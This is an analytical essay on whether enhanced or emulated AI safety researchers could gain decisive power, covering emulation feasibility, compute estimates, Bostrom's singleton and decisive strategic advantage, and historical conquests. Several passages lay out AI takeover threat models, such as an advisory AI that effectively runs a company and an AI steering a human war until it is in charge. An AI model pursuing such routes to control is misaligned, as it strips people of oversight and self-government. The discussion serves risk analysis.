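# Enhanced or Emulated AI Safety Researchers and the Power They Would Hold

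## Who the enhanced or emulated researchers would be

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) want to make a few AI safety researchers far more capable than anyone alive today, so that they can work out how to build very powerful AI safely before someone else builds it unsafely. Two technologies might produce such people. Biological enhancement would raise human intelligence by genetic or other biomedical means and leave the person a living human. Emulation would reproduce a particular person's brain as a computer program that thinks and behaves as that person would. People also call this program an upload. As of December 2026, neither technology has produced such a researcher, and nobody has emulated even a fly's brain.

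### The alignment problem

These researchers would work on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. This is difficult in part because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour rule by rule. They adjust billions of numbers in a large neural network until its outputs score well, and can only partly read the inner workings of the result. A network that behaves well in every test may have picked up aims that match the intended ones only under test conditions. With a weak system, the developers can notice the mismatch and train again. With a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, there may be no second attempt, because a system with the wrong aims could prevent people from correcting it. The blogger tsvibt, in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), calls this a one-shot problem and argues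 that theory is especially important for such problems, since researchers cannot rely on trial and error when the first error is fatal. Many researchers disagree and expect to learn what they need from weaker systems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, accept it and also conclude that humans lack the ability to tell when they have solved alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page in the online material to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that alignment does not look unsolvable to them, but they compare the situation to alchemy. Knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel quite different from merely believing that you know, yet the alchemists fooled themselves for centuries. Scientists still cling to pet theories until the evidence forces them to give them up, and this usually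 does little harm because one alchemist's mistake does not wipe out humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as their model of a better thinker, because he reached general relativity from a few faint hints in the evidence, long before satellite clocks could have made the answer obvious. They suggest that people a step or two beyond him might catch themselves rationalising, and might reach the point where the ideas they expect to work do work. This claim is more about judgement than brainpower, and it seems to be the weaker half of their argument. Einstein spent roughly his last thirty years on a unified field theory that led nowhere, so even he had the fault that enhancement is supposed to cure. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that enhanced people might overcome it.

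Proponents of enhancing human researchers argue against giving the problem to an AI instead. They say that an AI able to solve what defeats the best human researchers would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its solution. Enhanced humans, they think, would at least start out with ordinary human motives.

### Biological enhancement

Embryo selection is the form of genetic enhancement already on sale. A couple going through in vitro fertilisation usually has several embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, a statistical prediction of some trait. The couple then uses the scores to decide which embryo to implant. Nucleus Genomics, a start-up, says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits such as height and intelligence, according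 to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (December 2026). The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts the gain from using a rival company Herasight's intelligence predictor at six to nine IQ points.

How far to trust such figures is disputed. A polygenic score adds up the very small effects of many genetic variants, so the main question is how well the total predicts the trait. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* correctly objects that geneticists know of no definitive set of markers for intelligence, only hundreds of places in the genome where a variant very slightly raises or lowers a trait, but this does not show how well the total predicts. Buyers have little protection against poor predictions. As Live Science (2026) pointed out, there is no agreed standard for when the science is accurate enough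 to justify choosing embryos by it, and companies have little obligation to disclose which studies their products are based on.

Selection can only pick the best of the embryos a couple already has. Bigger changes would need other tools. Michigan Public (2026) describes a package of embryo screening, embryo editing, artificial wombs, and laboratory-grown eggs and sperm, which futurists call the "Gattaca Stack" after the 1997 film. Clinics sell embryo screening, but the other techniques are still being researched, and nobody has used any part of the package to raise a person above the existing human range of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, who say they are not experts in the relevant biotechnology, report that several researchers in the field see promising near-term approaches, but they call it very uncertain whether a plan like theirs would work.

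A researcher enhanced in this way would think better but otherwise be ordinary, with one body, one lifetime and a brain of the usual design running at the usual speed. If a couple selects an embryo this month, the child will turn eighteen in 2045 and then need some years for doctoral work. Enhancing adults would remove the wait, but no one has demonstrated a method with nearly as large an effect as the proposal needs.

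### Emulation

An emulated researcher need not be any cleverer than the original person, but the program could run faster than a brain if the hardware allows it, and its operators could pause, save and copy it. The program must preserve the person, so the field distinguishes emulation from simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it does so by reproducing the brain's own internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the person's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

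To build an emulation, researchers would record the activity of a living brain, slice and image the brain after death to map its connections (its connectome), and fit a computer model to the recordings and the map. Mapping can be done slowly because chemically fixed tissue does not change. Recording requires a living animal, and no laboratory has yet recorded 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, at single-neuron resolution, in any species. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend using worms, flies and young fish to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, then applying what is learned to brains too large to record in full. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse, the junction between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. Human checkers have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

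The record for a finished map belongs to a fruit fly. In September 2026 Berg, Beckett and colleagues, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count over 166,000 neurons in it and 125 million connections, and say that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". That is about half a million times as many neurons, and the fly alone took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, by the figure in MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Researchers expect a complete mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

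Biologists have had the full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986, but they still cannot reproduce its brain activity in a computer. Davy Deng, a researcher interviewed by the McGovern Institute, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that it omits, among other things, how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, and the electrical properties of the neurons themselves.

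In March 2026, the chief executive of Eon Systems announced on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, a claim that needs some care. The post included a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the mechanism. An event in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, switches on the matching sensory neurons in a simplified model of some 140,000 brain cells. The model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body and translates their activity into instructions like "turn" or "groom". The virtual body carries these out, and the cycle starts again.

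But other researchers had already trained the virtual body's controllers to walk and groom, and the brain model only chose among them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from the same month, argues that the video would look much the same if a three-line script replaced the brain model (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk). The Carboncopies Foundation, which itself promotes brain emulation, goes further in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* and argues that even a random number generator could look like a fly when it drives a body of that kind. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had warned against the claim. Eon's own write-up concedes most of the technical points, including that staff chose some of the links between brain and body by hand and that learning is largely missing. When the male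 fly's map set off a second wave of demonstrations in September, with flies apparently playing video games, Mineault checked those whose source he could find and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of the best-known demonstration had admitted that it was overtrained on a single music track and made little use of what the fly saw.

Eon's chief executive defended rough copies by saying that uploading comes in degrees. A reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* gave a more interesting defence. Artificial neural networks keep working after engineers prune them or inject noise, and the reader suggested that brains, which evolved in noisy conditions, may tolerate errors at least as well. Another reader replied that systematic errors, unlike random ones, don't tend to cancel out, and gave the example of LSD, since perhaps a microgram of it in the brain is enough to transform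 a mind. A third asked whether a person's abilities or values would fail first as the copy got worse. That question hardly matters for a fly but matters a great deal for a safety researcher, and nobody has the experimental evidence to answer it.

### Two plans for using them

Yudkowsky and Soares favour biological enhancement, with conditions that summaries of the idea often omit. They think the enhancement should be modest, taking researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. It should proceed slowly, inside a well-designed institution, and start with people who are already visibly altruistic. The researchers would not need to be superintelligent, only able to work out how to build a superintelligence that is aligned and stays that way. Yudkowsky and Soares would allow them years or decades to do this.

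To gain those years, the plan begins by shutting down frontier AI development, the work on the most advanced systems. The authors insist that the plan cannot run alongside continued development, and they think enhanced researchers could not win a six-year race against the AI industry. They present enhancement as the most promising of several options that humanity should fund after a halt, and invite people who dislike it to support the halt anyway. They are less definite about the number of researchers, writing of "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" in one place and "a large number of upgraded researchers" in another. The number matters because a dozen such people would pose a different political problem from ten thousand.

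The other, older plan is to upload human researchers. In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, gave a talk on how one might upload a human before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records his later discussion of the idea with Lisa Thiergart, the blogger jacobjacob and Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote an early roadmap for brain emulation. It starts with two familiar ways to make AI go well, slowing AI down or making alignment research more productive, and adds another, which is to take the alignment researchers we have and "simply" run them faster. OpenAI had proposed something similar that year with an automated alignment scientist. The hope is that there would be better grounds for trusting a mind copied from a human than for trusting a language model.

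This plan requires a great deal of neuroscience but no increase in the researchers' intelligence, and it would cost somewhere between billions and hundreds of billions of dollars. Davidad estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that proteins in the membranes of neurons would be an obstacle, because their densities affect how each cell responds and current scans do not show them. A less obvious risk, also raised in the dialogue, is that the software might not capture how synapses change with experience. The upload might then resemble the patient H.M., who could form no new lasting memories after brain surgery. Such an upload might discuss alignment well but could hardly carry out a ten-year research project on it.

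If one of the plans works, a small group of people will have abilities nobody else has, and their task will be to design the most powerful technology ever made. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, every rival developer has already shut down. They write that it is "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab here, and that the ordinary problems of trust and incentives are far more serious for any group with such a task. Tsvibt, who is if anything keener on enhancement than they are, makes wide access a condition of its benefits, because when only a few people have an empowering technology, a minority may capture it and evade society's rules, or those who have it may begin to go wrong themselves. A small team of enhanced or emulated researchers would be in that position. Foresight, originality and an accurate sense of one's own mistakes are useful for alignment, but they also help people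 get their way, so a group that could solve a problem nobody else could solve might also be able to overpower everyone else.

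## What counts as decisive power

A team of researchers that could defeat every army on Earth would have far more power than one that every government consults, and it would take much stronger evidence to show that a team could get that far. The usual term for the extreme case is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other respects large enough "to achieve complete world domination", as *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) quotes the book.

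### Bostrom's two terms

Under this definition, a group has the advantage if it could dominate the world, whether or not it ever tries. Money, allies and secrecy count towards its lead, as well as technology. Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the competition. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today.

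*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the contest between countries to build advanced AI, applies similar reasoning to rivals who are close behind. A country whose AI is many capability levels above today's might well dominate rivals who still had today's AI, but it might not be able to dominate the rivals it would probably face, whose AI would be only one level behind. The power of enhanced or emulated researchers would likewise depend on how far behind their rivals were. In Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, frontier AI development has stopped, so the team would be ahead of ordinary scientists and whatever AI existed at the halt. The uploading plan does not depend on a halt, so the same team might face companies whose AI had kept improving in the meantime.

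Some writers now use the term in a stronger sense. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that advanced AI gives its owner new weapons and defences, and that beyond some point the owner can keep its lead indefinitely or even widen it. Bostrom's definition does not mention duration. A team with a three-year head start would meet it if that were long enough to take control. But a team that expected to lose its lead in three years would have a reason to hurry.

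Bostrom also uses the term "singleton", which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, so discreetly that people hardly notice it. A singleton therefore need not be a tyranny, or even a government in the usual sense. Another example is a "transcending upload", an uploaded mind that becomes superintelligent through further enhancement and goes on to dominate the world. This is the closest of his examples to an emulated safety researcher, though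 it assumes much more enhancement than the uploading plan calls for. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race in which every country might be better off if all of them stopped, but none dares to stop alone.

A group can hold a decisive strategic advantage without creating a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's book, describes how it could in theory have used the monopoly to become an unchallengeable world government. Bertrand Russell at times supported using the bomb in this way, through a preventive nuclear war, and so did John von Neumann, one of the two thinkers Yudkowsky and Soares use as a benchmark for their enhanced researchers. In 1946 the United States instead proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under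 a United Nations agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union, and the plan collapsed.

It is uncertain whether the American nuclear lead was ever decisive. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book hosted by Katja Grace (2014), a participant named Lumifer doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled the Soviet Union, which had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, any small group involved would have struggled to do so. She also distinguished the people who work on a project from those who control it. The Manhattan Project scientists, for example, did not decide how to use the bomb they built.

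A singleton can also arise when nobody has a decisive advantage. Bostrom suggests that all advanced cultures might come to accept the same basic values and act on them together, or that a moral code might spread because its followers favour one another, which makes joining worthwhile for everyone else once enough people have joined. He adds that a singleton set up early could stop a small elite from using a technological breakthrough against the rest of humanity. So a world authority strong enough to supervise every emulation project might itself be a singleton, and might prevent the team from becoming one. The drawback is that a bad singleton has no independent states outside it. When one state among many goes wrong, its people can leave, other states can overtake it or intervene, and better-run countries can serve as models for reform.

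### Power to and power over

Both of Bostrom's terms describe extremes, and the team could have a great deal of power without reaching either. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales draws on political theory to distinguish two kinds of power. "Power to" is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, while "power over" is the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise do.

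Bales gives the example of a researcher who finds a cure for cancer. The researcher grows rich, the patients recover, and both can do more than before. Power over others is different, at least when it is illegitimate, because one party holds it at the other's expense. Bales limits the claim to illegitimate power because some power over others is harmless. A basketball coach, for example, decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and for their good.

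Bales is writing about AI systems, but the distinction came from thinking about people and fits them at least as well. If the team solved alignment and published the solution, it would be much like the cancer researcher. But Bales also explains how "power to" can disadvantage other people. Some resources are scarce, so an emulation project that bought most of the world's fast chips would leave fewer for everyone else. Changing the world also affects people who had no say in the change. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, for whom a person who plants trees or poisons forests "decides possibilities and burdens for generations to follow". Choosing the aims of the first superintelligence would be an extreme case. Bales calls humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation "disenfranchisement", and a team could do something similar to everyone outside it without giving them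 orders.

### Four levels of power

The lowest relevant level of power is scientific influence, where the team produces results that other people adopt because they work. This is "power to", and greater intelligence adds to it directly. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted by *Superintelligence 8*, criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Einstein's career supports this criticism, since Einstein changed physics but had authority over almost nobody.

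Influence can turn into control, though. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, imagines an AI that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it, and in practice the AI runs the company. A human team with a perfect record on a subject nobody else understood might be given the same deference.

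With a veto over one technology, the team could stop anyone from building a particular kind of thing, such as a superintelligence that nobody had shown to be aligned, but would have no special say over anything else. Such a veto could have little effect on most people. Governments already restrict access to some dangerous technologies, as Bales notes, and most people's daily lives go on as normal. But to impose a veto on an unwilling nuclear-armed state, the team would need some way to override that state, and if it could override every state, it could probably make them do other things too. A veto therefore stays well short of domination only if the states have agreed to it, or if the team controls something they all need to build the technology.

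Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a more dangerous lead, one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counts any serious global harm that kills at least ten million people as catastrophic. He introduced the term because an AI might attack too early, kill hundreds of millions of people and still fail to take over. He doesn't specify whether others could defeat the group that holds the lead. For a team of researchers, it is useful to add that they could, and to speak of a major but beatable advantage. A team with this advantage could win many confrontations or do terrible harm, but the rest of the world could still defeat it by acting together.

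Some unenhanced people already have something like decisive power. Sotala points out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. The team wouldn't need to be better than everyone at everything either. Sotala discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as capabilities that could do enormous damage. The skill each would require depends on how good the world's defences are at the time.

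Domination, in Bostrom's sense, means being able to override everybody else even when they combine. The EA Forum entry suggests that this may take much more power than threatening destruction, because a dominant power might have to be safe from any existing or future attack. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), argues that rivals only need enough power to resist, which usually takes less time to develop than enough power to dominate. This seems right for most weapons, but it fails if the leader can strike before the rivals know they need a defence.

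A team at this level might never use its power. Bales cites the philosopher Philip Pettit for the view that power over someone requires only the ability to control them. On that view, people would be under the team's power as soon as it could overrule them, even if it always treated them kindly. Bales also discusses a more lenient view, which he finds in the work of the philosopher Amy Allen, that power over people is not objectionable when it is used for their benefit. The team's members would presumably prefer this view, but the problem with it is that they would be judging what benefits everyone else.

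### How productive would a small team have to be?

One way to measure domination is by how much a small team would have to produce to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimated this in a guest contribution to Grace's reading group. He argued that new technologies do not typically give small groups a decisive advantage. A small group with better technology will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its lead is big enough to make up for its small size. It will also usually sell or lease its technology, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. To be an exception, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive, which Christiano thought was conceivable but unlikely.

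A 10,000-fold rise in productivity would let the team do with one billion dollars what now costs 10 trillion. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at 118.2 trillion dollars at market exchange rates. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts world military spending that year at 2.887 trillion dollars, or 2.5 per cent of world output. The table applies different productivity gains to a billion-dollar team.

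| Rise in productivity | Equivalent output | Share of world output | Compared with world military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | $1 trillion | 0.8% | about a third |
| 10,000-fold | $10 trillion | 8.5% | 3.5 times |
| 118,000-fold | $118 trillion | 100% | 41 times |

So even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team far short of outproducing the world. Ten trillion dollars was a larger share of world output when Christiano wrote, at about 14 per cent of the 2008 to 2017 average of 73.8 trillion dollars a year.

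A participant called diegocaleiro thought that Christiano had set the bar too high. The team would not need half the world's economy, because a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano answered that a 10,000-fold gain would still give the team only a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Current figures support both of Christiano's claims. They also support diegocaleiro's point, since a team at Christiano's own threshold would produce more than three times as much as all the world's armed forces.

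The military comparison overstates the team's power, however. Armed forces hold weapons and experience built up over decades, while a team that outspent them this year would start with no ships. The team's gains would also be mainly in research, and a 10,000-fold increase in research productivity would not speed up a shipyard by the same factor. On the other hand, dollar figures leave out whatever the team makes for its own use, which might include the most dangerous things.

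The team's budget matters as much as its talent. Ten researchers with a total of ten million dollars would need a million-fold gain to reach the same 10 trillion. For emulations, the calculation must also include the cost of computing. An emulated researcher who thinks a thousand times faster than a human, on hardware that costs a thousand times a human salary, produces no more per dollar than a human does, although the answers arrive much sooner.

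Christiano did accept one way a small group could jump ahead, which is if the resource it holds suddenly became far more valuable. If AI research capacity quickly went from a small share of the world's resources to most of them, a company with 0.01 per cent of the total could end up with 90 per cent. In 2025, 0.01 per cent of world output was about 12 billion dollars, so this could happen to a firm of fairly ordinary size. He thought it not too likely, because the change would have to be both fast and unexpected, and clearer communication could make it even less likely.

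For a team of safety researchers, the resource would be knowledge of how to align a superintelligence. If every government wanted a superintelligence and only the team knew how to make a safe one, the team's share of world output would be a poor measure of its bargaining power. But governments might take the knowledge by force. Christiano expected an economically dominant firm to be much more likely to lose its assets to force than to get away with stealing everyone else's. An emulated team would be especially vulnerable because its members would be files on computers that somebody could seize.

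### Cortés and Pizarro

Small forces have overthrown much larger powers without anything like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec empire in Mexico between 1519 and 1521, and Francisco Pizarro did the same to the Inca empire in Peru in the following decade. Joshua Fox, a participant in Grace's reading group, offered both conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage. He wrote that a few hundred men had conquered a large empire without resupply or reinforcement from Europe, and that it was no fluke because it happened twice.

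Other participants objected. One pointed out that the Spaniards killed the enemy's leaders or held them hostage, and brought diseases they were immune to, so it was not clear that they would have won without these advantages. Another said that the force was much larger than a few hundred, because many local rebels and malcontents had joined it. Fox was also wrong about reinforcements in Cortés's case. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited most of the men.

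Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied years later that local allies did not weaken the example, because an AI taking over the world would have allies too. He argued that the takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which had the AI as its strategic adviser, and that when the war ended the AI would somehow be in charge. This is a good answer to the point about allies. Bostrom's definition includes advantages other than technology, and skill at exploiting other people's quarrels is surely one of them. A very intelligent team might have that skill too.

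Disease is harder to classify. Immunity was an advantage, but the Spaniards had neither planned nor understood it, and nobody knows how the wars would have gone without the epidemics. If any luck that helped the winner counts as an "other advantage", then every winner had a decisive one, and the term no longer helps predict anything. A fairer test is what an informed observer would have expected beforehand. Two successes are not enough to establish that, because failed expeditions count too. In 1528 the same Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, with similar weapons and the same immunities, and only four of them reached Mexico.

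The conquests show that a small group can take control of a society of millions without matching its output or numbers, by seizing its leaders and recruiting others to do most of the fighting. They show much less about intelligence, since Cortés's victory is not usually attributed to his men being cleverer than the Aztecs. The conquests also fell far short of taking over the whole world. The Spaniards had the backing of a kingdom across the ocean, and their opponents had never met an enemy with ships, guns and horses. Modern states would at least recognise most of the weapons that a team could use against them, and they have had five centuries to study the conquests.

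Small groups may also fail to keep what they win. Mexico and Peru became possessions of the Spanish crown, and rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541. The Spaniards' local allies also did badly. According to the participant who brought them up, they had joined wrongly assuming that they would keep their favoured position after the war. A government that helped a team of enhanced researchers to defeat its rivals would be making a similar bet, against people who were better at predicting the result.

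## How large a lead emulation would give

Any lead an emulated researcher had over the original person would come from being software. Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, lists speed, copying and saved states among the advantages. Shulman's own work develops two more: experiments on how to train a mind, and unusual trust among copies.

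### Speed

If a project ran 50 researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, each would live through about 833 years (10,000 ÷ 12) in a calendar month, and the team would put in 500,000 researcher-years (50 × 10,000) in a calendar year. The team size and speed-up come from a thought experiment on Arbital, a website that hosted Yudkowsky's writing on alignment.

The team would add only about 5 per cent to the world's research labour, since UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018 and there are surely more now. In alignment, which has at most a few thousand people, the team would do at least a century's worth of the field's present work every year. But a large country that cared enough could match that amount of work by hiring.

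The team's advantage would come from long, unbroken thought and working as one group, rather than from the amount of work it could do. A scientist who needs thirty years to get from a first hunch to a finished theory would need about 26 hours at this speed. No country could match that by hiring more people, who don't help much when each step of a theory depends on the one before. The same 50 people would also remember all of the work, whereas the world's other researchers have different employers and problems, and often learn of each other's results from papers that appear months late.

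Nobody knows how well a human mind would use 833 years, though. Scientific careers rarely last more than fifty or sixty, and a faithful emulation would copy any limits the brain has on memory or the capacity for new ideas. Ordinary computers would also seem 10,000 times slower to the team. Salamon counts this as a safety benefit, because the researchers could watch an experimental AI in slow motion. But they would also wait 833 years of their own time for a one-month training run to finish. The speed-up therefore helps theory far more than experiments, whether on a computer or in a laboratory.

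### The computing power the team would need

Running one brain at 10,000 times normal speed takes as many operations per second as running 10,000 brains at normal speed, so the team of 50 would need as much computing power as 500,000 emulations at normal speed. In Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, estimates for a single brain range from 10¹⁵ operations per second, for a model that averages over groups of neurons, to 10⁴³, for one that follows individual molecules. Experts at a workshop held for the roadmap mostly expected the right level of detail to lie somewhere between a network of spiking neurons, at 10¹⁸, and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell, at 10²⁵.

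The world's AI computing capacity is usually measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low precision that AI uses. *Largest AI Data Center*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts global capacity at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s on 31 March 2026. The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and at that rate it would have reached about 45 million by December. The December figure may be somewhat lower, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch's July figures, reported in Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (2026), imply about 44 million,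 but they include some sites still under construction. The table assumes 40 million.

| Level of detail | Operations per second for one brain | H100s for 50 researchers at 10,000 times | Multiple of world AI capacity | Speed of 50 researchers on all the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 500,000 | about 1/80 | 800,000 times human speed |
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 500 million | about 12 | 800 times |
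| Electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10²² | 5 trillion | about 125,000 | about 1/12 of human speed |
| The same with cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 5 quadrillion | about 125 million | about 1/12,500 |

The model that needs the least computing power would fit into a single large project, but it averages away individual neurons and would probably not preserve the person. With spiking neurons, the team would need about twelve times as many AI chips as exist on Earth. A project with one per cent of the world's AI chips, which would still be very large by today's standards, could run its 50 researchers at only eight times human speed. If the emulation has to follow the electrical state of each part of each neuron, all the AI chips in the world could run only four people in real time.

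These figures are optimistic, because they assume that each chip always works at its peak rate, which rarely happens, and that low precision is good enough for a brain. They also ignore the time signals take to travel between chips. The roadmap's spiking model updates 1,000 times for each second that the brain experiences. At a speed-up of 10,000, it would update every 100 nanoseconds, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. A single emulated researcher would need about ten million H100s, which would fill many buildings. Signals between distant parts of a living brain take several milliseconds, so the emulated signals could take several updates to arrive, but today's hardware probably still could not reach this speed at any price. The roadmap predicts that early emulations will run close to human speed.

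Better hardware and software could narrow the gap. If capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world as a whole would close the twelvefold gap in less than three years, and a project with one per cent of the chips would reach the same capacity in about eight. The world would need about thirteen years for the electrical model. Nobody is likely to have a human emulation much sooner than that, but much of the recent growth comes from rising spending, which cannot keep multiplying at this rate for another decade. The economist Robin Hanson expects that once a first, needlessly detailed emulation works, engineers will easily cut the computation it needs by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky has replied that such cuts would require a deep understanding of how the emulation thinks, and that anyone with that understanding could also upgrade it.

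### Copies, saved minds and training experiments

A project could also use the same chips to run copies. Training the first specialist in a field takes years, but each further copy needs only hardware. At a speed-up of 10,000, ten years of training would take less than nine hours, and the project could then run as many copies of that specialist as its chips could hold. Shulman argued in 2008 that once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, a project's supply of experts is limited only by its supply of computers.

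People's output varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that a project could reduce this variation by saving an emulation regularly, working out when it was at its best, and starting a fresh copy from that moment for each new task. The project would delete the copy when the task was done and use the same chips for the next one. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the emulation would first read up on the subject, and the project would then save it again and use that version for a series of short subtasks.

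For a safety team, this method suits checking a proof or reviewing code better than inventing a theory. Each restart erases whatever the copy has worked out since the save, and the 833 years are valuable because such work accumulates. A copy kept fresh this way therefore cannot also build up centuries of experience.

Shulman expects more from experiments on training. An emulation project could compare teaching methods on the same person, which a school cannot do. It could put thousands or millions of copies through different courses, test them all, and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, and the project would delete the failures. But the successes would build on one another, unlike the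 one-off gain from saving a mind at its best.

Emulated researchers might eventually become cleverer in this way, not just faster. The method would be expensive, since a million copies at normal speed would use twice the computing power of the whole team in the example. Many people would also find it ethically appalling, and Salamon acknowledges that moral objections might prevent it.

Copies might also trust one another more than colleagues usually can. They begin with the same motives and loyalties, which a project can examine closely before it makes the copies. It can put the saved version through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the software directly while the emulation responds. No army or intelligence service can vet a recruit in this way. Trust would fade as the copies had different experiences, unless they agreed to let the project delete them after a limited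 time.

### Shulman's superorganisms

The word "superorganism" usually describes an ant or bee colony, whose members die readily for the good of the whole. Shulman applies it to a lineage of emulations whose members would each accept deletion for a shared aim. He argues that such lineages would be more productive than emulations who care about their own survival, and that competition would therefore favour them.

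This requires people who would agree to be deleted, and Shulman thinks there are enough of them. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that psychological connection and continuity matter, rather than personal identity itself. For someone who agrees, deletion in favour of a copy saved last night may be no worse than waking up with no memory of the evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive a teleporter that destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that they die. Shulman admits that the survey question concerns a person's successor, not a sibling copy running at the same time. Even people who care about their own survival in the ordinary sense might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death, knowing that other copies would carry on their work.

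The economic part of the argument is that wages will fall until they only just cover the cost of hardware, because somebody will make another copy as long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs. Once wages are that low, even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for computers, and emulations who insist on staying alive can no longer pay for their hardware. A superorganism also has less need for patents or courts to protect an improved mind from piracy, because its members would not copy themselves against the lineage's interest.

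Governments could forbid all this, but Shulman doubts that the ban would last. An economy of emulations might double every few weeks, and a country that allowed superorganisms could quickly outgrow one that didn't, and perhaps disarm it. Such a country might also take greater risks. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack but certain to lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a nine in ten chance of dying, while a superorganism would lose copies that it could soon replace, using hardware built with the spoils of war.

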